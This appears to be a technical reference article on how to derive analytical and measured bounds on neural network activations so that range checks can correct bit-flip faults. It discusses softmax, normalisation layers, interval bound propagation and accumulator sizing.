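# Deriving Safe Bounds for Neural Network Activations by Analysis and by Measurement

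## What an activation bound is and what it protects against

An activation bound, also called a restriction bound, is a lower or upper limit on the numbers that one layer of a neural network may output. The software that runs the network checks each number against the limits and corrects any that falls outside them. This is meant to protect against hardware faults. Cosmic-ray neutrons, alpha particles and electrical disturbances occasionally change a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 without damaging the chip, which is called a soft error. If the bit belongs to a number inside a running network, the network may give a wrong answer with no crash or warning, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that may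 not brake in time because its image classifier labels a truck as a bird.

The traditional remedy is to run the computation more than once. Triple modular redundancy runs three copies and takes the majority result, which adds 200% to the computation. A range check adds far less. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a range-checking system called Ranger, which added an average of 0.53% extra arithmetic over eight networks.

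A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. The results, called the layer's activations, become the input of the next layer. A very common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x), replacing negative sums with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. ReLU sets no upper limit on activations, so a sum of 10^38 comes out as 10^38.

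Clamping supplies the ceiling. It replaces each activation x with

min(max(x, low), high)

where low and high are the two bounds. With bounds of 0 and 10, a 7 stays 7, a −2 becomes 0 and a 1,026 becomes 10. As long as a healthy network's activations all lie between the bounds, its answers are exactly what they were without the clamp.

### One flipped bit

The damage from a bit flip depends mostly on which bit flips. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. For ordinary numbers the value is the mantissa, between 1 and 2, times 2 to the power of the stored exponent minus 127. The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leftmost exponent bit changes this to 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 (calculated for this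 reference). *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which the same flip turns into 1.25 × 2^125. Flipping the 16th bit of the mantissa changes that number only from the sixth decimal place on.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every 32-bit number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and trained weights are nearly all that small. A flip there almost always goes upwards. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked at the weights of three image classifiers and found the top exponent bit at 0 throughout, while the next three exponent bits were almost always 1. A flip in one of those three therefore shrinks the weight, which rarely matters. When they injected single faults into the classifier ResNet-50, flips of the top exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of the harmful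 weight faults and 96.1% of the harmful activation faults. (For a number from 1 up to 2 the same flip sets all eight exponent bits to 1, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number".)

Bit flips do less damage in formats with a smaller range. The 16-bit format float16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768 (calculated for this reference), far below 10^38. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float, so a flip can produce values about as large as in that format. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that language models recover worst from flips in bfloat16, followed by 32-bit floats, float16 and quantized integers. Even in float16, flipping the top exponent bit did the most damage. The small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 62.79% on a test of yes-or-no questions when that bit flipped,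 and at least 80.46% when a bit at any other position flipped.

The same applies to fixed-point formats. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats. In the image classifier CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 caused silent data corruption 26.65% of the time in the format with 21 integer bits and 0.22% of the time in the one with five.

### Why large errors spread and small ones fade

Suppose one activation is wrong by an amount e. A neuron in the next layer that reads it through a weight w receives a sum that is wrong by w × e, and in a fully connected layer every neuron reads it. One error has become hundreds, each in proportion to the original. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived a worst-case limit for this process. If a single neuron fails in layer l of a network with L layers, the output error is at most

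C × K^(L−l) × w_out × (the product of N × w over all layers after l)

Here C is the largest value that the faulty neuron can send, K is the steepest slope of the activation function, N is the number of neurons in a later layer, w is the largest weight leading into that layer, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. The proofs assume functions such as the sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, but the step that carries an error from layer to layer uses only the function's steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU.

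With one later layer of 100 neurons and no weight above 0.05, the factor after C is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. A faulty value of 10 can then shift the output by at most 2.5, and a faulty value of 1.7 × 10^38 by about 4 × 10^37 (calculated for this reference). Real errors seldom add up as badly as the worst case, but the output error still scales with C, and a restriction bound gives C a finite value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also proved that if C has no limit, no network tolerates even one neuron that sends arbitrary values, because a neuron in the last layer can send a number large enough to outweigh everything else.

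Small errors usually don't affect a network's answer. ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so it removes small errors in negative sums, and it removes even enormous errors if they are negative. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring activations, which discards any error in the others. A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so all the scores can change slightly without changing the answer. In the image classifier AlexNet, Li and colleagues found that ReLU or pooling erased 84.36% of injected faults before they reached the last layer. About 5.5% of the rest changed the final ranking.

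Can one be sure, though, that a bigger error at the start means a bigger error at the end? Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, argue that it usually does, because most operations in a network are monotonic: as the input grows, the output only ever rises or only ever falls. They go through the operations in turn:

- In a convolution or matrix multiplication, a deviation x₁ larger than x₂ gives |x₁w| ≥ |x₂w| for any weight w.
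- ReLU, max-pooling and average-pooling never turn a larger input into a smaller output.
- Batch normalisation, once training is over, is a straight line wx + b.
- Softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, has the slope f(1 − f) with respect to its own score, and this is positive because f lies between 0 and 1.

A chain of such operations is also roughly monotonic, so pulling an outlier back towards the normal range should reduce the error at the output, even though the new value is still wrong.

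"Roughly" is needed because one fault can reach the same neuron by two routes with weights of opposite sign. Chen and colleagues give the example of the function 100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0), which falls while x is between 0 and 1 and rises steeply after that. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can behave this way. The activation function Swish is also not monotonic, nor is local response normalisation, an older technique that rescales each activation by its neighbours. The approximation still works well in practice. Chen and colleagues used it to search for the bits whose flipping changes a network's output, testing a few bits per number and inferring the rest. They found 99.56% of these bits with 99.63% precision.

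The measurements that started this line of work support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues recorded the values in a fault-free AlexNet and found that they ran from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. They then examined a sample of corrupted activations in float16. Of the erroneous values that led to a wrong answer, 80% lay outside the normal range of their layer, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. An out-of-range value is therefore a strong sign of a harmful error, but a range check cannot catch the fifth of harmful values that lay inside the range. The smallest network they tested, a five-layer classifier called ConvNet, was an exception. With so few layers and only ten possible answers, even small deviations could change its output.

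### Faults in stored weights and in computed activations

A bit flip can do damage for longer in a weight than in an activation. Weights stay in memory across inputs, so a corrupted weight can distort every answer until the program loads a fresh copy. An activation belongs to a single input, and the next input overwrites it. Geissler and colleagues reflected this difference in their experiments by leaving each weight fault in place for 1,000 images but drawing a new activation fault for every image.

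Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. This corrects most faults in stored weights and also protects activations while they wait in ECC memory for the next layer. It does not catch faults in arithmetic. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory computes the check bits from that product, so they match it. For this reason, when Chen and colleagues designed Ranger, they assumed that ECC or a simpler parity check guards the main memory, cache and registers, and they studied only faults in the arithmetic units and the small registers between them. They also assumed correct inputs, intact control logic and, in their main tests, at most one fault per run.

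The assumption about memory is optimistic for some hardware. ECC takes up chip area and computing time, so designers often reserve it for selected blocks, and it typically cannot correct several flipped bits in one word. Huang and colleagues point out that not all graphics processors and on-chip memories have full ECC. Unprotected on-chip buffers are especially worrying because a chip may read the same buffered number many times, spreading one fault to many results. Li and colleagues calculated that such buffers can raise the failure rate of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, more than a hundredfold.

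Bounds on activations also give some protection against weight faults, because a very large weight produces a very large activation when it multiplies an input that is not close to zero. Hong and colleagues tested this with ReLU6, a version of ReLU that caps its output at 6. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In AlexNet, ReLU6 reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 3%, but adding such a function to an existing network often requires retraining the network from scratch.

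### From detecting unusual values to correcting them

The 2017 study used ranges only to raise an alarm. Li and colleagues recorded the range of each layer in a fault-free network, widened it by 10% to allow for unfamiliar inputs, and treated any activation outside the widened range as a symptom of a fault. The 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, reports that this detector caught 92.5% of the harmful faults, averaged over three networks and three floating-point formats. An alarm does not correct the output, so the program has to run the input again, which may take too long for a car in traffic.

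*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) corrects abnormal activations caused by faulty weight memory, rather than only detecting them. Its clipped ReLU passes values between 0 and a threshold T and sets everything else to zero. T starts at the largest activation observed in each layer and is then tuned downwards, without retraining the network. At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, AlexNet classified 69.36% of a set of small images correctly with clipping and 51.16% without it, compared with 72.8% when there were no faults.

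Ranger, which followed in 2020, sets an outlier to the nearest bound instead of to zero, and it applies the bounds after pooling and similar operations as well as after the activation function. In Chen and colleagues' tests on six image classifiers, it reduced the SDC rate (the share of injected faults that end in silent data corruption) from 14.92% to 0.44%. Those tests used fixed-point numbers, where a single bit flip cannot produce a value near 10^38, so the percentages do not apply directly to floating point.

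### Too tight, too loose, and where the limit comes from

A bound that is too tight can alter correct values on any ordinary input, and may spoil answers that the network would have got right. A bound that is too loose does harm only when a fault occurs, which is rare, by letting a harmful value pass or clamping it to something nearly as bad. Chen and colleagues give an example of a loose bound. A fault after a pooling step turns a 2 into 1,026, and the next layer copies it into all its outputs. A bound of 1,000 at the end of that layer leaves every output at 1,000. A bound of 10 placed directly after the pooling step would have left them at 10, which is still wrong but close enough that the rest of the network can probably tolerate the error.

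Chen and colleagues describe two ways to derive a bound. The first uses the function's own limits, such as tanh's output range of −1 to 1. A limit that follows from a layer's arithmetic, its weights and the allowed input range is an analytical bound. For functions with no upper limit, such as ReLU, they use statistical sampling. They run sample data through a fault-free network, record each layer's activations (a step called profiling) and use the recorded values to choose a limit, called a statistical bound.

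A correctly derived analytical bound cannot alter a correct value, because it covers every input the network may receive, but it may be so wide that it stops very little. A statistical bound stays close to the values the network produces in practice, and the designer can set it below the observed maximum, trading some accuracy for more protection. But it is derived from a sample, so a new input may produce a correct activation larger than any in the sample.

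## Bounds that follow from the operation itself

The simplest analytical bounds need neither the weights nor the input range, because some operations have a limited output whatever goes into them. Several activation functions are of this kind:

| Function | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x) | between −1 and 1 |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−x) | between 0 and 1 |
| arctangent | arctan(x) | between −π/2 and π/2 |
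| ReLU6 | min(max(x, 0), 6) | from 0 to 6 |

Mathematically, tanh stays strictly between -1 and 1, but floating-point arithmetic rounds tanh(20) to exactly 1, so a range check has to accept -1 and 1 as well.

A function like this limits the error that any earlier fault can cause in its output. If a bit flip turns a sum of 0.8 into 10^38, tanh returns 1 instead of 0.66, so the activation is wrong by only 0.34 (calculated for this reference).

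The limit holds only if the hardware computes the function correctly. The sigmoid's formula contains a division, which a chip may carry out by computing a reciprocal and multiplying by it. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual processor instructions while language models were running. They traced one wrong answer to a single flip that had changed a reciprocal from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. A sigmoid computed from such a reciprocal could come out far above 1, so it can make sense to check a function's output against a limit that, mathematically, it cannot exceed.

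### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns a row of n scores into n weights:

p_j = e^(x_j) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n))

Each softmax weight is a positive term divided by a sum of positive terms that includes it, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) points out that softmax reduces to the sigmoid when there are only two scores.

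The weights must also add up to 1, which restricts them further. If a fault changes a weight from 0.01 to 0.9, the new value is still between 0 and 1, but the row adds up to 1.89. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the sum can tighten separate ranges, using three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Going by the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first is larger by at least 0.2.

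Softmax is at the centre of attention, the operation by which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) combines information from different parts of a text. For each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, the network computes a score for every token it may draw on. Softmax converts the scores to weights, and the network uses these to average the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from each token. One coordinate of the result is

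o = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n

Replacing every v_j with the largest of them cannot lower this sum. Since the weights add up to 1, the new sum equals the largest v_j. The same argument with the smallest v_j gives the lower limit. If the values for a coordinate are −2, 0.5 and 3, the output lies between −2 and 3 whatever the scores are. This constraint is useful for fault protection, but *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) treats it as a drawback because it limits what the network can express, and reports that removing it made training less sensitive to its settings.

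The range that bounds an average changes with every input because its ends depend on the values being averaged. A program could find the smallest and largest values as it runs and check the output against them, but if a fault has corrupted one of the values, the permitted range stretches to include it. Setting a limit in advance requires a bound on the values themselves, and these come from weighted sums, which have no built-in limit.

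### Normalisation layers

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to keep them in a manageable range. Layer normalisation takes the d activations that represent one token, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

y_i = (x_i − μ) / σ, where σ² is the average of (x_i − μ)²

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) derives the sum of LayerNorm's outputs and the sum of their squares. The outputs add up to zero because deviations from a mean always do. Their squares add up to exactly d because the squared deviations add up to dσ² and LayerNorm divides each deviation by σ.

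These two facts limit every single output. Suppose one of them is t. The other d − 1 outputs must then add up to −t, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at −t/(d − 1) each. That smallest sum is t²/(d − 1), so

t² + t²/(d − 1) ≤ d

The left side equals t² × d/(d − 1). Dividing both sides by d/(d − 1) gives t² ≤ d − 1, so no output can exceed √(d − 1) in magnitude.

The network then multiplies each output by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the result differs from the bias by at most |gain| × √(d − 1). This limit does not grow with the network's depth or the size of the incoming values. Real implementations also add a small constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the divisor larger and the outputs smaller. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) confirms that the output vector's length is at most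 √d.

Llama and many other language models use root-mean-square normalisation, a simpler variant that does not subtract the mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as √d × h/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. No entry of a vector can be larger in magnitude than the vector's length, so before any gain is applied, no entry of the output can exceed √d in magnitude.

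For d = 4,096, the limits are 63.99 for layer normalisation and 64 for the root-mean-square version. Typical values are far lower because the squares average 1. Most entries lie near 1 or below, and at most 40 can exceed 10. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest would usually be about 3.8, roughly a seventeenth of the limit (all calculated for this reference). A check against these limits would therefore miss a fault that turns a 1 into a 50.

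The arithmetic does not justify lowering the bound to 5 or 10. Sun and colleagues show that some tokens in a healthy language model have a few enormous activations, which can still be far above 1 after normalisation. Finding how far below 64 a particular layer's activations stay requires measurement.

A more serious weakness is that a fault before the normalisation can destroy a token's information while every output stays within bounds. Suppose 4,096 activations are each 1 or −1, and a fault changes one of them to 1,000,000. Root-mean-square normalisation reduces it to 64, which is within the limit, but divides the other activations by the same enlarged number, shrinking their magnitude from 1 to 0.000064. If the fault produces 10^38 instead, the square is too large for a 32-bit float, so the divisor becomes infinite and all 4,096 outputs become zero (calculated for this reference). *Massive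 Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect in fault-free networks, where a few very large activations almost entirely determine the divisor and push the ordinary ones towards zero.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in *ReaLM* when they flipped high-order bits in the results of matrix multiplications in the language models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The most sensitive multiplications were the last one in the attention step and the last one in the feed-forward step, which both feed into a normalisation layer. The multiplication that produces the attention scores was much less sensitive, which they attributed to softmax keeping its outputs between 0 and 1.

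Chai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, layer normalisation was the least vulnerable component. When a fault changed the normalisation's output, the model's final output was wrong less than 2% of the time in most cases, compared with over 18% for faults in the output layer of the smallest Qwen3 model. The two results are probably compatible, because Chai and colleagues attributed each fault to the component it occurred in. A fault inside the normalisation may corrupt only one entry, while a large error from the previous layer can rescale all of them.

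Huang and colleagues also found the last feed-forward multiplication to be the most fragile part of a transformer block. Faults in this multiplication in the final block lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 76.78%. They attribute this instead to the multiplication compressing a long vector into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. Because the multiplication both shortens the vector and feeds a normalisation layer, these experiments don't show which explanation matters more.

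### Checking the sum inside a softmax

An operation's arithmetic can also give bounds on its intermediate results. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one such bound to protect the softmax denominator in attention.

Softmax implementations normally subtract the largest score in the row, m, from every score before computing the exponentials, to prevent overflow. The weights stay the same because the factor e^(−m) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Each term e^(x_j − m) is at most 1, so the sum of n terms is at most n.

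The lower limit comes from the way graphics processors handle long rows. They work through the scores in blocks and keep track of the largest score in each block, m_k. The term e^(m_k − m) is part of the sum, and so is the corresponding term from every other block. All the remaining terms are positive. Therefore

e^(m_1 − m) + e^(m_2 − m) + … ≤ sum ≤ n

with one term on the left for each block. Take a row of eight scores in two blocks, (2, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 0, −2). The largest score is 2 and the block maxima are 2 and 1, so the sum must lie between 1 + e^−1 = 1.37 and 8. The correct sum is 2.21 (calculated for this reference).

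If the computed sum falls outside the range, the program can recalculate it. The faster version of the method instead replaces it with the lower limit, computed from the block maxima. In the example, dividing by 1.37 rather than 2.21 makes every weight in the row 1.62 times too large. The weights no longer sum to 1, but their order and ratios are unchanged, so the same parts of the text still contribute most to the token's result. Dai and colleagues argue that this is accurate enough because attention usually concentrates on a few positions, and the scores near the maximum make up most of the sum.

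That argument is weaker for a row whose attention is spread evenly. If all the scores are equal and each block holds 64 of them, the true sum is 64 times the lower limit. Replacing the sum with the lower limit then makes the attention output 64 times too large, which can put it well outside the range of the values it should average (calculated for this reference). Recomputing would avoid this but take some extra time. As with any range check, errors that leave the sum within its limits also go undetected. In the example, a sum of 5 would pass and would shrink every weight to 44% of its correct value.

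Dai and colleagues call the method selective neuron value restriction, because they apply the range check only where an error leaves the order of the weights intact. A wrong exponential can make the wrong token look important, so they protect the exponentials more strictly, with checksums. They add up groups of scores, carry the totals through the same calculation, and test whether the product of a group's exponentials equals the exponential of its total. If not, the program corrects the scores from the checksums or recomputes the exponentials. An error in the row maximum needs no correction, since it cancels like the correct maximum would. (In practice this requires that the exponentials neither overflow nor all round to zero, which a maximum corrupted to 10^38 would cause.)

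On an Nvidia A100 processor, the combined protection detected about 97.2% of injected faults, with a false alarm rate of 5.9%. The false alarms presumably come from rounding in the checksums, as a correct sum cannot leave its range by more than a rounding error. Checking the denominator separately repaired faults better than the conventional method of limiting only the finished softmax weights to the range 0 to 1. Most of the errors remaining after correction were between 0 and 0.02, while those left by the conventional method were spread between 0 and 0.15. For an attention layer of medium size, the protection added an average of 14.3% to the running time, whereas computing the softmax twice and comparing the results added 62.5%.

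### Faults after a bounded function

If bounded functions limit errors, a network could use them throughout. Hong and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with a bounded function such as tanh to limit the damage from memory faults. Chen and colleagues tested whether this also helps against computation faults in three image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, and compared the replacement with Ranger.

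In models that already used tanh, the replacement reduced the SDC rate by 0%, partly by definition, since replacing tanh with tanh changes nothing. Ranger still reduced the rate significantly in the same models, which is more informative because it shows that tanh's built-in limits had left many harmful faults. A fault can also occur after the tanh, for example in a pooling step, where tanh no longer limits the values.

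Suppose a fault changes a tanh output from 0.5 to 1,024.5, and the next layer multiplies it by weights of 0.05 and −0.05. That layer's sums shift by about 51 in either direction, and the next tanh turns nearly all of them into 1 or −1. These activations are all within tanh's range, but each now reflects little except the sign of one weight. Clamping the faulty value to 1 before the next layer used it would have limited the shift to 0.025 (calculated for this reference).

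In models that used ReLU, switching to tanh helped, though less than Ranger. When Chen and colleagues counted only steering errors of more than 120 degrees, the rates of silent data corruption (SDC) were between 4.76% and 9.48% with tanh and between 0% and 0.27% with Ranger. Across all the models in the comparison, switching to tanh prevented 31.54% of SDCs. Once the network has been retrained, the switch adds nothing to the running time.

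One of the steering networks, Nvidia's Dave, also shows that a limit on the final output may give little protection. Dave passes its result through an arctangent to obtain an angle in radians, so its output always lies between −π/2 and π/2. That range allows very large steering errors, and a small change in the arctangent's input can cause a large change in the angle. Ranger reduced the average SDC rate of the other steering network from 24.98% to 0.49%, but Dave's only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Even with Ranger, 4.01% of faults moved Dave's steering angle by more than 120 degrees. Chen and colleagues then trained a version that gives the angle in degrees, and that share fell to 2.23%.

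## Bounds computed from the weights and the input range

A trained network's weights are fixed, so a neuron's weighted sum has limits whenever its inputs do. Interval arithmetic finds these limits by computing the worst case. For the upper limit, it sets each input to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, then computes the weighted sum and adds the neuron's constant bias. For the lower limit, it swaps the maximums and minimums and does the same calculation.

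Take a neuron with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1:

upper limit = 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.8

lower limit = 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 = −0.2

ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the activation lies between 0 and 0.8. The input (1, 0, 1) produces 0.8, so any upper limit below 0.8 would alter a correct value.

Repeating this calculation for every neuron in a layer gives the input ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. Functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, the sigmoid and max-pooling, need no worst-case search, since applying the function to both ends of a range gives the new range. Researchers call this procedure interval bound propagation and mostly use it to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer, but it works equally well with the full range of pixel values. According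 to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), finding every limit in a network takes as much computation as four ordinary runs of that network. For fault protection, a designer has to do this only once, before the network goes into use.

### Integer ranges in SIRA

Chip designers also compute such ranges, to decide how much hardware a network's sums need. Many small devices run quantised networks, which store weights and activations as integers of a few bits. The hardware adds up their products in a register called an accumulator, which must be wide enough to avoid overflow, but extra width wastes circuitry. *SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025), short for scaled-integer range analysis, presents a method for finding the right width on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

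SIRA starts from the range of the network's input and goes through the operations in order. Where it can, it splits each range into an integer part and the two constants that convert the integers to real values:

real range = scale × [smallest integer, largest integer] + offset

Multiplying by a constant changes only the scale and offset, and adding a constant changes only the offset. For a matrix multiplication or convolution, SIRA applies the worst-case rule to the integers.

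In one of the paper's examples, a layer has two inputs, which range from −7 to 7 and from −5 to 5. The neuron with the largest possible sum has the weights −8 and −8, so its sum can reach 8 × 7 + 8 × 5 = 96. A signed accumulator of P bits holds numbers from −2^(P−1) to 2^(P−1) − 1, so an 8-bit accumulator, which can hold up to 127, is enough. A designer who knew only that the inputs and weights were signed 4-bit integers, from −8 to 7, would have to allow for 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 and use nine bits (calculated for this reference).

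Umuroglu and colleagues tested SIRA on four image classifiers, the largest with 4.2 million parameters. The accumulators were on average 22% narrower than the number formats alone would have required, and 63% narrower than the usual 32 bits. The required width varied from 8 to 24 bits between layers. The narrower accumulators on their own saved only 3% of the basic logic cells across the whole chip.

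They also ran the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the classifier MobileNet and compared the observed ranges with the computed ones. In the first layer with quantised activations, every observed range lay inside the computed range, and some were narrower. This comparison doesn't show whether a gap arises because the computed range is too wide or because the images don't include an input that would reach its end.

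Ten of that layer's channels were constant whatever the input, one at 0.48 and nine at 0. Such a channel has the tightest possible bound for fault detection, because any other value must be an error. A designer might as well remove the channel, though, since a constant could replace it.

SIRA's ranges stay narrow partly because of quantisation. A quantiser rounds each activation to one of a fixed set of levels and clips values outside their range. A 4-bit quantiser, for example, passes at most 16 distinct values to the next layer, however wide the range of its input. The levels usually depend on training or calibration data, so the analysis benefits indirectly from measurement. An ordinary floating-point network with ReLU has no such clipping.

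### Ruling out overflow with the sum of absolute weights

A simpler limit ignores the signs of the weights. If no input exceeds M in magnitude, then

|w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n| ≤ M × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

*Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) uses this inequality to guarantee that an accumulator never overflows. Overflow is a serious error because an integer sum that exceeds the largest representable value wraps around to a large negative one. The inequality also covers every intermediate total, regardless of the order of the additions, because leaving out terms cannot increase the right-hand side.

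For non-negative inputs of N bits and an accumulator of P bits, the guarantee holds if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most

(2^(P−1) − 1) / 2^N

With 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit accumulator, the limit on the sum of a neuron's absolute weights is just under 128. A neuron with 512 inputs would therefore need an average absolute weight below 0.25. Because the weights are integers, at least three quarters of them would have to be zero (calculated for this reference).

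Few networks meet this condition by chance, so Colbert and colleagues enforce it during training. They represent each neuron's weights as a direction multiplied by a size (the sum of the absolute weights) and cap the size at the limit. They also round every weight towards zero, because ordinary rounding could push the sum over the cap. When the hidden layers had to fit 16-bit accumulators, their networks with 8-bit weights and activations kept an average of 99.2% of the floating-point performance, and an average of 98.2% of the weights in those layers were zero. Training can therefore give a network tight analytical bounds, but it changes the weights, so it doesn't help someone who wants to protect an existing network.

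When the inputs cannot be negative, as after ReLU, this limit is looser than the one from interval arithmetic because it adds the absolute values of negative weights, which can only lower the sum. For the neuron with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, this limit is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while interval arithmetic gives 0.8.

### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a quantity as if it varied independently. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1] because it subtracts the largest x from the smallest and the smallest from the largest. The same kind of overestimate occurs in a network when two neurons respond to the same pixel and a third neuron subtracts one's output from the other's.

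Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, give a slightly larger example. Let x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, and add the two expressions

1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z

When the two expressions are added, the x and y terms cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic bounds the first expression by [−2, 4] and the second by [−3, 5], then adds these bounds to get [−5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

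The first layer of an image classifier does not have this problem, because each pixel can take any value regardless of the others. The problem starts in the second layer, whose inputs all depend on the same pixels. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that each later layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

The overestimates from interval arithmetic can compound from layer to layer. Suppose two activations each lie between −1 and 1, so that together they fill a square, and each layer rotates the square by 45 degrees. After one layer the square stands on its corner. Interval arithmetic gives only a range for each coordinate, which amounts to drawing an upright box around the rotated square, and this box is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next layer rotates the whole box, including its empty corners,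 so the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After ten layers the computed range is [−32, 32], although the square itself is upright again and its coordinates still lie between −1 and 1 (calculated for this reference).

Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect, and it is much stronger with many activations. Krukowski and colleagues proved that for k random rotations of n activations, the computed range grows to about (√(2n/π))^k, while the true range stays near √(2n/π). With 512 activations and ten layers, the computed range is roughly 4 × 10^12 and the true range is roughly 18 (calculated for this reference).

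### Growth with depth

Rotations are a special case, but ordinary layers behave similarly. Consider a layer with 512 inputs between 0 and some maximum, weights with a mean absolute value of 0.04, and half of the weights positive. In the worst case, the inputs with positive weights are all at their maximum and the others are all at 0. The upper limit is then

256 × 0.04 = 10.24

times the input maximum, leaving the bias aside. ReLU sets the lower limit to 0, so the next layer starts from the same situation with a range about ten times as wide. After ten such layers the limit is 10.24^10, or about 1.3 × 10^10, for inputs that were at most 1.

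If the weights are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the activations themselves shrinks by about a fifth per layer (calculated for this reference).

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derived the same growth factor for networks with random weights. The average width of the computed ranges increases in each layer by

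(n / 2) × the mean absolute weight

where n is the number of inputs per neuron. With a common way of choosing the starting weights, known as Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n / 4, and it reached 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. To keep the factor at 1, Shi and colleagues start training with much smaller weights, whose standard deviation is √(2π)/n. For 512 inputs that is about 0.005, a tenth of the value in the example above (calculated for this reference).

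*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the true range with the computed range for random networks without activation functions. With two layers and 500 neurons between them, the true range is about 5.6% as wide as the computed range. For deeper networks, this fraction is at most 5.6% raised to the power of the number of layer pairs, so with ten layers it is below one millionth (calculated for this reference).

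Training changes the weights, so results for random weights may not carry over exactly. de Bruin, Zivkovic and Corporaal (2020), in *Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Accumulator-constrained Processors*, provide figures for trained image classifiers. For each layer they worked out how many integer bits an accumulator needs according to the sum of absolute weights, and how many it needs for the sums that occur with real images. These are their figures for AlexNet. Each extra bit doubles the range, which gives the last column (calculated for this reference):

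| Layer | Bits by calculation | Bits by observation | Approximate ratio of the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 13 | 8 | 32 |
| Convolution 3 | 14 | 8 | 64 |
| Convolution 4 | 14 | 7 | 128 |
| Convolution 5 | 13 | 7 | 64 |
| Fully connected 6 | 13 | 7 | 64 |
| Fully connected 7 | 13 | 7 | 64 |
| Fully connected 8 | 13 | 6 | 128 |

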